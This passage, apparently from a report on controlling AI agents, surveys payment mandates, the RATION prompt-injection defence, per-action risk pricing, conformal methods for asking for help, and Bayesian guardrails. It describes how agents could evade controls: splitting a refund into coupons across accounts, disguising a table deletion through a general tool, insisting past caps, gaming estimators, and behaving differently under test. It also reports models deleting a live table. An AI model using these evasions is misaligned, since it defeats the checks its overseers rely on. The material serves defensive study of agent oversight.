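Under AP2, the checks happen outside the agent. The merchant must check the basket, and the company that supplies the payment credentials must check the payment, as must the card network if there is one. These checks must run in deterministic code, so that a purchase can't be approved by persuading a language model. The screen where the user signs must not rely on a language model either.

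A budget is harder to enforce than a limit on each order, because the software has to remember earlier payments. Farigate, a small vendor of software that checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that its gateway records budgets and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. One vendor may not represent the industry, but this example shows that a signed mandate can include a budget before the software can enforce it. AP2 also has a rule against spending the same mandate twice, but the shopping agent itself has to follow it, so a payment company would be wise to keep its own count.

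Shops are starting to build these mandates into their systems. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard, includes them as an optional extension. The extension works only if both the business and the agent's platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

Spending mandates make risk tolerance easy to see, because a user who authorizes $1,000 has accepted that the agent may waste all of it. But they cover only the money spent. A $60 ticket for the wrong day can ruin a $3,000 holiday, yet it counts as a loss of at most $60 against the budget.

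### RATION's limits from requests and past runs

Most of an agent's actions have no price. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue and Rutgers universities, tried to budget for these actions by counting them. The system, which they released in October 2026, is mainly meant to stop prompt injection.

Before a job starts, a language model assigns the user's request to a category, such as scheduling or payments. It then turns any limits in the request into rules that software can check. Du and colleagues call these explicit constraints. A rule can restrict a value (send the report only to Alice), the size of one action (at most $200 per transfer) or a total (at most three emails).

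The category also comes with limits based on past runs of similar tasks. The agent may use only the tools that appeared in those runs. It also has caps on total tool calls, on calls that change data or contact somebody, and on tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. RATION sets each cap at the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 would have exceeded it. By the union bound, no more than about 15% of ordinary runs would have exceeded one or more of the three caps.

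A simple program without a language model checks every tool call before it runs. It blocks calls that break an explicit constraint or use a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed one of the three caps, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the call is necessary for the user's request. The program then raises that cap by 50%, and the agent can propose the same call again.

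The caps therefore work more like alarm thresholds than a fixed budget, but the alarm goes to the agent instead of a person. A cap of 20 calls rises to 30 after one intervention, 45 after two and more than 1,150 after ten, so an agent that keeps insisting can continue. Du and colleagues designed this for tests with no user present and suggest that a product could ask the user instead.

If the language model twice fails to produce valid rules from the request, RATION also loses its explicit limits and carries on with only the limits from past runs. Stopping to ask would be safer, as with Citigroup's missing price data.

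### What RATION prevented

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of tasks that include prompt-injection attacks. DTap is the hardest for RATION. It covers 14 kinds of work, and an AI agent developed its attacks.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without RATION | Attacks that succeeded with RATION | Tasks completed under attack without RATION | Tasks completed under attack with RATION |
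|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Of the 13 rival defences in the main comparison, only one stopped more attacks on DTap than RATION did. It restricts the agent to a narrow set of tools, which cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. With no attack, the agent completed 80.4% of DTap tasks with RATION and 80.7% without any defence.

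These results are strong, but Du and colleagues tested their own system under favourable conditions. They set the caps using other tasks from the same collection, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than a company's old records would resemble next month's work. Attackers who know how a defence works and can keep revising their attacks also tend to succeed more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest.

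The researchers turned on one kind of limit at a time, on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap, to find out which kinds were effective.

| Limits switched on | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit totals as well | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools as well | 6.4% | 5.9% |
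| Caps on calls and tokens as well | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The explicit limits account for about three-quarters of the improvement on the telecom tasks and 85% on AgentDyn. The caps on calls and tokens prevented no further attacks on the telecom tasks, but on AgentDyn they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by another 4.5 percentage points. Task completion under attack on AgentDyn also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%, though that difference may be partly due to chance.

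This order of testing can understate how much the caps help. If a limit on recipients and a cap on calls would both stop the same attack, the results attribute the success to the limit on recipients because the researchers switched it on earlier. But the exact level of the caps made little difference: attack success changed by no more than 0.4 points when the researchers moved them from the 95th percentile of past runs to the 80th, or to the highest value.

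On AgentDyn, explicit totals from the user, such as "at most three emails", cut successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%, a much larger improvement than the caps from past runs provided.

### Do call counts measure risk?

Counting calls makes sense when the harm comes from repetition. Du and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants a log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent is allowed to restart it, but repeated restarts keep the service offline. On AgentDyn, agents also made more calls and used more tokens when they were attacked than when they did the same tasks without an attack, so an unusually high count is some evidence of an attack.

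But adding a calendar entry and deleting a customer database add the same amount to a count, since each is one call that changes data. An agent can also use less of the cap by combining actions. One email to 500 people uses less than three emails to three people, unless the user's request includes a limit on recipients. Token counts are an even worse measure of harm, because a careful check of a contract uses more tokens than a short instruction to sign it. The counts measure how unusual a run is, which is useful for raising an alarm, but they don't measure how much damage the run could do.

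The researchers set the default budget at the 95th percentile of past runs, and nobody decided how much harm was acceptable. If agents have routinely made 40 unnecessary changes per task, RATION will treat 40 as normal. The hospital committee in Melbourne instead started with the number of extra falls it would accept. Du and colleagues note that a company could choose the 99th percentile to interrupt less often, but the company still wouldn't be deciding how much harm to accept.

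### A price for each action

In *Insuring Every Action* (May 2026), Chen, a risk management and insurance researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposes charging for the possible harm itself. In this design, called the Actuarial Action Interface, the agent never holds the passwords to a database or payment system. It proposes an action, and separate software calculates a price. If a reserve can cover the price, the software subtracts it and the action can go ahead.

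The price depends on a comparison with a safe default, a weaker action that the contract fixes in advance. For a large payment, the safe default is to draft it for a person to approve, and for deleting a table it is to record the proposal in a log. The price is the extra risk of doing the real thing:

price = *ρ*(loss from the action) − *ρ*(loss from the safe default).

The function *ρ* converts an uncertain loss *L* into one number. Chen's standard choice is *ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) ln E[e^(*γL*)], where E means the average over possible outcomes and *γ* sets how heavily large losses count. In an invented example with *γ* = 0.005, a 10% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 both have an average loss of $10, but *ρ* is about $13 for the first and $181 for the second. Armstrong found that a penalty of this kind can also restrain traders.

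Reading data, adding records and making small payments don't use up any of the risk budget. The software deducts from the budget for changing or deleting existing data, making large payments and making commitments to outsiders. It adds a safety margin to each deduction and can set that margin with a statistical method called conformal prediction. If too little of the budget remains for an action, the software carries out the safe default or refers the decision to a person. It doesn't restore the deducted amount when an action turns out well.

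The union bound then limits the total loss. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the loss from action *s* has at most an *αₛ* chance of exceeding its price, and that these chances add up to no more than *α*. Then, with probability at least 1 − *α*, total losses never exceed the total the agent has paid, which can't exceed its starting reserve. For *α* = 5% and 1,000 actions, equal shares allow each action a 0.005% chance that its loss exceeds its price. Chen used equal shares and left for later work whether giving larger shares to early or late actions would be better.

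### How much reserve an agent needs

Chen applied the interface to four kinds of work and measured how large a reserve it took to release half of the agent's authority, meaning half of its possible actions after giving more weight to the more serious ones. The answer was 289 units for customer refunds, 576 for online retail, 1,014 for airline bookings and 6,457 for database maintenance. The database agent thus needed 22 times as much as the refund agent. (In another passage, Chen puts the database figure above 8,000, so the ratio is approximate.)

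The gap comes largely from one action, deleting a table, which can't be undone without a backup. The software assigned it about 6,400 units of risk, while a contractual cap kept the figures for refund actions much lower. A company therefore can't reuse one budget across departments. A reserve of 1,000 units would let the refund agent do everything but prevent the database agent from doing almost anything of consequence. The refund environment was a simulation with only five scenarios, and the retail and airline tests replayed old records, so the ratio shouldn't be generalized to those industries.

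The database tests also show that when one action carries most of the risk, a small increase in the budget can greatly increase losses. Chen replayed 360 runs with different reserves. A reserve of 6,250 units was too small to cover deleting the table, so no agent could do it, and the average loss was $227. A reserve of 6,500 units was enough for one deletion. At that level, 53% of runs included a deletion, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with roughly $1,075 with no limit.

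In a small live test, three models each worked on two database tasks, five times per task. With a reserve of 500, the interface prevented every loss in all 30 runs, as expected, because every harmful action needed more than the reserve. With a reserve of 6,500, on the task involving a table that was still in use, the two OpenAI models each deleted the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five. All three models had the same budget, so the difference came from the actions each model proposed.

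### Ten coupons instead of one refund

Splitting a large action into small ones, as the invoice agent could with a $3,000 bill, can also defeat a risk budget that scores each action separately. Chen tested this with a $500 refund. The software scored the refund at 675 units and refused it because the reserve was 500. But coupons of $50 or less scored zero, so the agent could give away the same $500 in ten coupons without using any of the reserve.

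Chen's remedy is to price the running total. If *E* is the amount given to one customer so far, the total charge is

Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50.

Each new coupon costs the increase in Φ. The first is free and each of the other nine costs 75, which adds up to 675, the same as the single refund. This works for any split, because the intermediate totals cancel out:

[Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀)] + [Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁)] + … + [Φ(*Eₙ*) − Φ(*Eₙ*₋₁)] = Φ(*Eₙ*) − Φ(*E*₀).

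Equal charges don't fully solve the problem, because an agent with a reserve of 500 could still issue seven coupons, worth $350, before the reserve ran out. Chen therefore also has the software calculate the charge for the whole bundle before releasing any of it. This works only if the software identifies the ten coupons as a bundle before the first one goes out.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a companion paper, proves the cancelling result and shows that it applies only within one accounting boundary, such as one customer over one period. If the agent splits the ten coupons between two accounts that belong to the same person, each account receives $250 and uses up 300 units, for a total of 600. If it spreads them over ten accounts, the coupons again use up no units. Splitting the work between sessions, companies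 or other agents has a similar effect.

Dropping the free allowance would remove the discount, but each new account might still have its own reserve. The real protection is to combine everything under the same control into one total, as trading firms do when they limit the whole firm as well as each desk. This is harder for agents because one agent can start others, and there may be no record of who controls whom.

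A harmful action can also be disguised as an ordinary one. In another of Chen's tests, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software treated it as an ordinary outside request and deducted 230 units instead of 1,000, so the command ran within a reserve of 500. A stricter version examined the command itself and deducted the full 1,000, but it recognised only the patterns in the test, and there are many other ways to damage a database.

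### Pricing harms that nobody has seen

The guarantee on total losses depends on accurate prices. If every price is half of what it should be, an agent with a $10,000 reserve can cause $20,000 of losses and its accounts will still balance. Prices for common mistakes can be based on past losses, but a price for a harm the agent has never caused is much harder to justify.

A company could set a high price for an action at first and lower it as evidence accumulates. Suppose an action could cost at most $100,000, and the agent has done it 100 times without harm. By the rule of three, the chance of harm could still be as high as 3%, so the company should charge at least $3,000. After 10,000 clean trials, it could charge $30. This approach is easy to defend, but it needs a credible maximum loss and trials that resemble future use. The old trials become much less relevant if an attacker finds a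 new trick or the model inside the agent changes.

Simulation can provide more trials, and Chen suggests it as one way to estimate losses. But a simulation includes only the harms its designers thought of, and some of Cruise's staff had considered the scenario in which a pedestrian was injured unrealistic. A more cautious method is to calculate the price under several plausible models of the world and charge the highest. Similarly, when an agent's proposal is unclear, Chen considers up to five possible readings and charges the highest price among them. But the people who choose the models can still leave out the relevant one.

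It also matters who decides how much of the budget each action uses. A team that wants its agent to do more has a reason to set these amounts low, much as JPMorgan's trading office benefited from a new model that halved its measured risk. Chen fixes the safe defaults in the contract so that the agent's operator can't pick a convenient comparison later. An insurer that had to pay for the losses would have reason not to set the amounts too low. That incentive weakens for a disaster larger than the insurer's capital, since the insurer can't lose more than it has.

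For some actions, nobody can justify an estimate of either the probability of a loss or its maximum size. Any number would be a guess, and adding it to a ledger would make the total look more reliable than it is. A company should leave those actions out of the budget and either block them with a hard limit or have a person approve each one.

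## Agents that ask for help only when unsure

Approving every action that nobody can price takes a lot of a person's attention. An agent could ask only when it is unsure, but someone has to decide how unsure it must be before it asks. A language model may report 70% confidence and be right only half the time, so a rule such as "ask below 70%" doesn't correspond to any known error rate. With conformal prediction, a person instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and a calculation on past cases gives the threshold for asking. The same method can also set the safety margins in Chen's pricing scheme.

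### Two bowls and a microwave

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model. They called their system KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one that is safe to microwave and a metal one that could start a fire.

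Suppose the robot's owner accepts a 15% error rate. The method then has five steps:

1. Collect 400 situations like those the robot will face, and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. For each situation, have the language model list four possible actions, add "an option not listed here", and record the model's confidence in each. The score is 1 minus its confidence in the right action, so a high score means that the model nearly ruled out the right answer.
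3. Sort the 400 scores and take the 341st smallest. (85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. The extra case stands for the new situation.) Say this score is 0.8.
4. In a new situation, keep every action that would score 0.8 or less, which means every action with a confidence of at least 0.2.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks which to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the figures might be 0.93 and 0.04, and the robot would go ahead.

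The method works because the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. When it is, the robot keeps the right action. If that is the only action kept, the robot does it. Otherwise the robot asks, and the person picks it.

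### What the 85% covers

The guaranteed 85% success rate is an average over situations like the calibration cases, so the chance of success in a particular situation can be lower. Suppose three-quarters of instructions are clear and the robot gets 95% of them right, while the rest are vague and it gets 55% right. The average is 85%, but an owner who usually gives vague instructions will see far more mistakes than that average implies.

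The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration cases. If the 400 cases drawn happened to be unusually easy, the threshold would be too strict and the robot would act alone too often. Ren and colleagues therefore chose a more cautious threshold, to be 99% confident of reaching the target with the cases they had drawn. With 400 cases and a 15% error rate, this means using roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

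An average also counts a fire in the microwave the same as a toy block on the wrong side of a bowl. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that use software tools. An outsider's text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never set the recipient or a bank account. If a method certifies the whole action at once, many harmless fields can hide failures in a rare dangerous one. The paper's method instead gives each kind of field its own threshold and risk budget. In tests with six language models, it kept to those budgets more consistently than the other methods tested.

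### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food and tidied an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a set level. They had tuned this method to plan as accurately as KnowNo in simulation.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
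|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10% to 24% compared with other methods. That helps, but a robot that asks in 92% of trials still needs somebody nearby. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would ask less often.

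The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is optimistic given how programmers treat approval prompts. If the kitchen robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person answers a tenth of those requests wrongly, the error rate could rise by as much as 6.7 percentage points.

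### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Conformal risk control extends the method from wrong answers to other kinds of loss, including harm. A scoring model rates the risk of each action an agent proposes, and the action runs only if its score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, developers take *n* past cases in which they know whether the action was harmful. They choose the highest threshold for which

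(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the acceptable rate. The added 1 treats the next case as if it were harmful. With 400 cases and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most 19 harmful actions, because 20/401 is 4.99%.

Even if no past action was harmful, the left side can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1). So 400 cases can't support a limit below about 0.25%, and a limit of one in a million would take 999,999 cases. (The rule of three asks for about three times as many because it gives 95% confidence in the rate, while this formula controls an average.)

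*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One trained model scores each proposed action. A second examines the actions that score above a threshold and decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abort the task, so the user sees only some of these actions.

On 150 harmful tasks, CORA intervened correctly in 79.8%, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, a phone agent with no such check. CORA's rate of needless interruptions was 19.2% on those tasks and 0.4% on 150 harmless ones. On another test, MobileRisk, it detected 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones.

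CORA's rate of harmful actions was 4.37%, higher than the 3.58% for AutoGLM alone and the 0.40% for GPT-5 alone. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate to extreme caution or to its ending tasks early. Even so, the results are better evidence that CORA can hold harm near a chosen level than that it reduces harm.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but their formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those that CORA doesn't let run. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and CORA lets 200 run, the limit allows ten harmful actions, or 5% of those that run.

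### Long runs of actions

An agent can have a low rate of harm per action but a high rate per job, because a job with one harmful action among 20 has a per-action rate of only 5%. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *G-CARB* by replaying 984 recorded runs from each of two fairly small language models. They first set a threshold to control the rate of harmful actions.

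| Model and limit on harmful steps | Harmful steps | Runs with harm | Runs with harm and no guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The method met its limit every time, yet in three of the four cases it prevented no harm at all.

The paper's fix is to calibrate on whole runs. For each possible threshold, the software replays the recorded runs up to the point where it would have stopped the agent, and counts a run as harmful if anything harmful had happened by then. With a 5% limit, harm fell to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3, but the software stopped about half of Qwen2.5's runs and almost all of Qwen3's. In a variant that performed about as well as the main one, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks without help and Qwen3 completed 0.2%.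 With no guard, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6%.

A better scoring model would probably stop fewer harmless runs, since this one added up a few fixed weights. But Yu and colleagues prove that no scoring model can make up for missing information. Suppose a harmful action and a harmless one look identical to the software, and 20% of such actions are harmful. To keep the harmful actions it allows to 5% of the total, the software must block at least 75% of these actions, including 75% of the harmless ones.

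KnowNo handles long tasks in a similar way. It scores each calibration sequence by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action, and sets a single threshold for the whole sequence. This avoids dividing the total risk among the steps, which can be needlessly cautious. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also calibrates on complete tasks, for robots whose models turn camera images directly into movements.

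### Confident mistakes

Conformal prediction doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters whatever the question, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time. It made up for the weaker model by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

However, the robot doesn't warn the person when the model is confident but wrong. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.95 confidence and the plastic one 0.03, only the metal bowl remains as an option, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The 15% error allowance permits such mistakes as long as they are uncommon. Lowering the allowance would catch more of them, but the robot would also ask more questions in other cases.

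Other researchers have tried to improve the confidence figures before calibration. Introspective Planning improves the language model's reasoning so that it asks fewer unnecessary questions, and another method retrains the model to leave fewer options open. Both mainly reduce the number of questions. For an action as dangerous as heating metal, a hard limit would be safer because it would apply however confident the model was.

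### Changed conditions

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in offices may encounter unfamiliar bowls in a home, and a phone agent may encounter a redesigned payment screen. The same problem arises if a model detects tests and behaves differently during calibration.

CORA can give more weight to calibration cases that are common in actual use. If a payment app accounts for 10% of the calibration actions but 40% of real ones, each of its cases gets a weight of 4. This corrects for a different mix of familiar apps, but not for an app that was missing from the calibration data or an update that makes a familiar button do something new. In those cases, developers have to collect new examples and calibrate again.

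### When the agent changes its own data

Retraining an agent can also change the conditions. Suppose the wholesale firm calibrates its invoice agent and then retrains it to settle more invoices. The new version takes different actions, so the old records no longer represent its behaviour. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated on one version of a controller isn't valid for the next. It proposes adding a safety margin for how much the scores could change between versions, which requires a known bound on that change.

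In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) limit how far a new version of an agent can depart from an old one known to be safe enough. If the old agent chose a certain action 2% of the time and the new one would choose it 30% of the time, the ratio is 15. Capping the ratio at 5 would reduce the 30% to 10%, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

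The software starts with a very low cap, which keeps the agent close to its old behaviour, and raises it gradually. At each level, it uses the old records to estimate the harm, giving more weight to actions that the new version would take more often. It stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the limit.

In one test, a very small language model designed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its designs eventually broke the rules for a usable sequence. The cap kept that share down, and a limit somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. That limit is reasonable when a failure only wastes one attempt, but far too high for payments.

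The method needs a safe version to start from, stable surroundings and a way to calculate how likely each version is to take each action. Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee holds on average, so it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

### Blocking an action by its probability of harm

Some proposed guardrails estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block it if the estimate exceeds a threshold chosen by people. This is difficult because the estimate depends on which theory of the world is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

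Suppose four theories fit the evidence to different degrees, and people have set the threshold at 10%. The figures are invented.

| Theory | How plausible it is, given the evidence | Its estimate of the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average estimate, weighted by plausibility, is 3.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. But if C is true, the real risk is 20%.

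The proposed guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. With *α* = 0.05, it keeps C, because 8% is more than 0.05 × 98%, and drops D, because 2% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The highest estimate among the remaining theories is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

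The bound depends on how plausible the true theory was before any evidence came in. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times that starting plausibility, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true chance of harm ≤ highest estimate among the theories kept,

for every action at every moment. Unlike conformal prediction, this doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, and the agent's own choices may affect the data.

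In return, the true theory must be on the list from the start, and the software must correctly calculate how plausible each theory is. Somebody must also define harm so that its probability can be calculated under each theory. Nobody can currently do all this for an agent that acts in the real world.

### How cautious the guardrail becomes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions. If a reward was too high, the game exploded and ended. The agent began with 1,024 equally plausible theories of how the rewards worked. To get 95% confidence from the bound, *α* would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. At that level, a theory with only that share of the total plausibility can block an action.

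With *α* near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *α* near 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average estimate, though sometimes the agent both died more often and earned less. These results from the game therefore give little reason to prefer the cautious method at settings that leave the agent useful.

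A loose threshold is unsafe over many actions, even with perfect estimates. A guardrail that used the true theory still let the agent die often at a threshold of 10%, because the risk built up over as many as 25 actions.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to limit needless caution, how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough, and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that proposes many actions could settle on one whose risk the estimator underestimates.

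### Scientist AI

If the estimator were a capable AI model, it might also have goals of its own and could report a low risk for actions that advanced them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. It could serve as a guardrail for agents that have goals. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it.

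*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the predictor's design and a formal case for its safety. The training data separates claims from facts. A web page that calls a chemical harmless becomes "this author wrote that the chemical is harmless", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop it from imitating people and their motives. Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events.

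Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if it goes ahead with the odds if it does nothing. If the risk of harm is 0.1% without the action and 1% with it, the odds rise about tenfold. The guardrail blocks the action if the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds the threshold. Chen's pricing scheme also compares an action with a safe default, but it measures the difference in losses. A limit on the increase in odds treats a rise from one in a billion to ten in a billion much like a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so the people who set it would also need to consider the absolute risk.

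The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar training scores. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

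These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues don't measure either quantity. They argue that *R* is tiny because causing serious harm that is difficult to bring about would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a predictor is unlikely to make by accident. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. The second argument is harder to check. Training could favour dangerous predictors indirectly, through some feature that also improves their predictions. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether training meets their requirement.

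The theorem also doesn't cover errors that don't come from hidden aims. A predictor could underestimate the danger of an action because its data contained too little about that danger, and the guardrail would let the action through. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

The project was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. The safety case specifies what the system that separates claims from facts must do but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments to test its assumptions were still proposals at the start of July. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

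## Do limits still work when the agent is highly capable?

LawZero intends its guardrail for agents that may know far more than their overseers. Most systems in the earlier cases, such as insulin pumps and order-splitting software, did not look for ways around their limits. Human traders sometimes did, and a highly capable AI agent could be much better at it.

The argument for setting a limit and then letting the agent act has three premises:

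- The agent knows more about each decision than its overseer does.
- It acts too fast, or too often, for anyone to check each action properly.
- Its aims are close enough to the overseer's that it will mostly use its freedom well.

Greater capability strengthens the first two premises, because waiting for approval holds back a faster agent more, and a reviewer has less to add when the agent is better informed. But it doesn't bring the agent's aims closer to the overseer's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most of today's agents probably have no hidden agenda, though they can still misbehave, and that hidden agendas may become more common once agents act for many different people and for one another.

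### How much freedom to give a biased expert

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a principal should give a better-informed agent whose preferences differ from the principal's. Suppose the wholesale firm also has an AI agent that orders stock. The right order, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars). The agent can see *θ* but the owner can't, and the agent always prefers to order *b* more than *θ*. The loss from an error is the square of its size.

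With no limit, the agent orders *θ* + *b* every time and the loss is *b*². If the owner decides alone, the best guess is 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. If the owner caps orders at *c*, the agent orders what it prefers until that reaches *c*, and orders exactly *c* from then on. The expected loss is then

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

A small increase in the cap *c* changes the loss by *b*² − (1 − *c*)² per unit, which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. This cap is the best one for any bias *b* up to 0.5, and it reduces the loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

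| Agent's bias | Best cap | Expected loss with that cap | Expected loss with no cap | Expected loss if the owner decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.1, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the agent decide, and the cap adds only a little. As the bias grows, the cap matters more, but the benefit of delegating shrinks. At 0.5 there is no benefit, because the agent always wants to order at least 0.5 and the cap allows no more, so it always orders 0.5, which is what the owner would have guessed.

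Holmström showed that a simple range of permitted actions is the best rule in this setting. Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to much more general preferences in *Optimal delegation* (2008) and found that a range is still best if the agent's aims are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. With poorer alignment, the best rule can have gaps. For example, it might allow a small order or a large one but nothing in between.

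These results assume that the owner sticks to the limit. That can be hard, since an owner who learns the agent's preferred order can work out *θ* and will want to overrule the agent. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) studied a principal who can't make a binding promise but deals with a long series of agents, and found that a threshold is best when the bias is small.

The owner also has to know the bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent could have, and nothing about which actions are likely to be right. It shows that setting the rule for the largest bias protects the principal against every smaller one. Its optimal rule involves chance, so it is more complicated than a cap, but the ordering example shows how caution can increase the expected loss. If the bias could be as high as 0.3, the owner sets the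 cap at 0.7. If the bias turns out to be only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.0087 under a cap of 0.9. But if the owner sets the cap at 0.9 and the bias is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.0633, compared with 0.0540 under a cap of 0.7.

### Why a veto can be worse than no oversight

Approving each action amounts to holding a veto. Wouter Dessein analysed such vetoes in 2002 and found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

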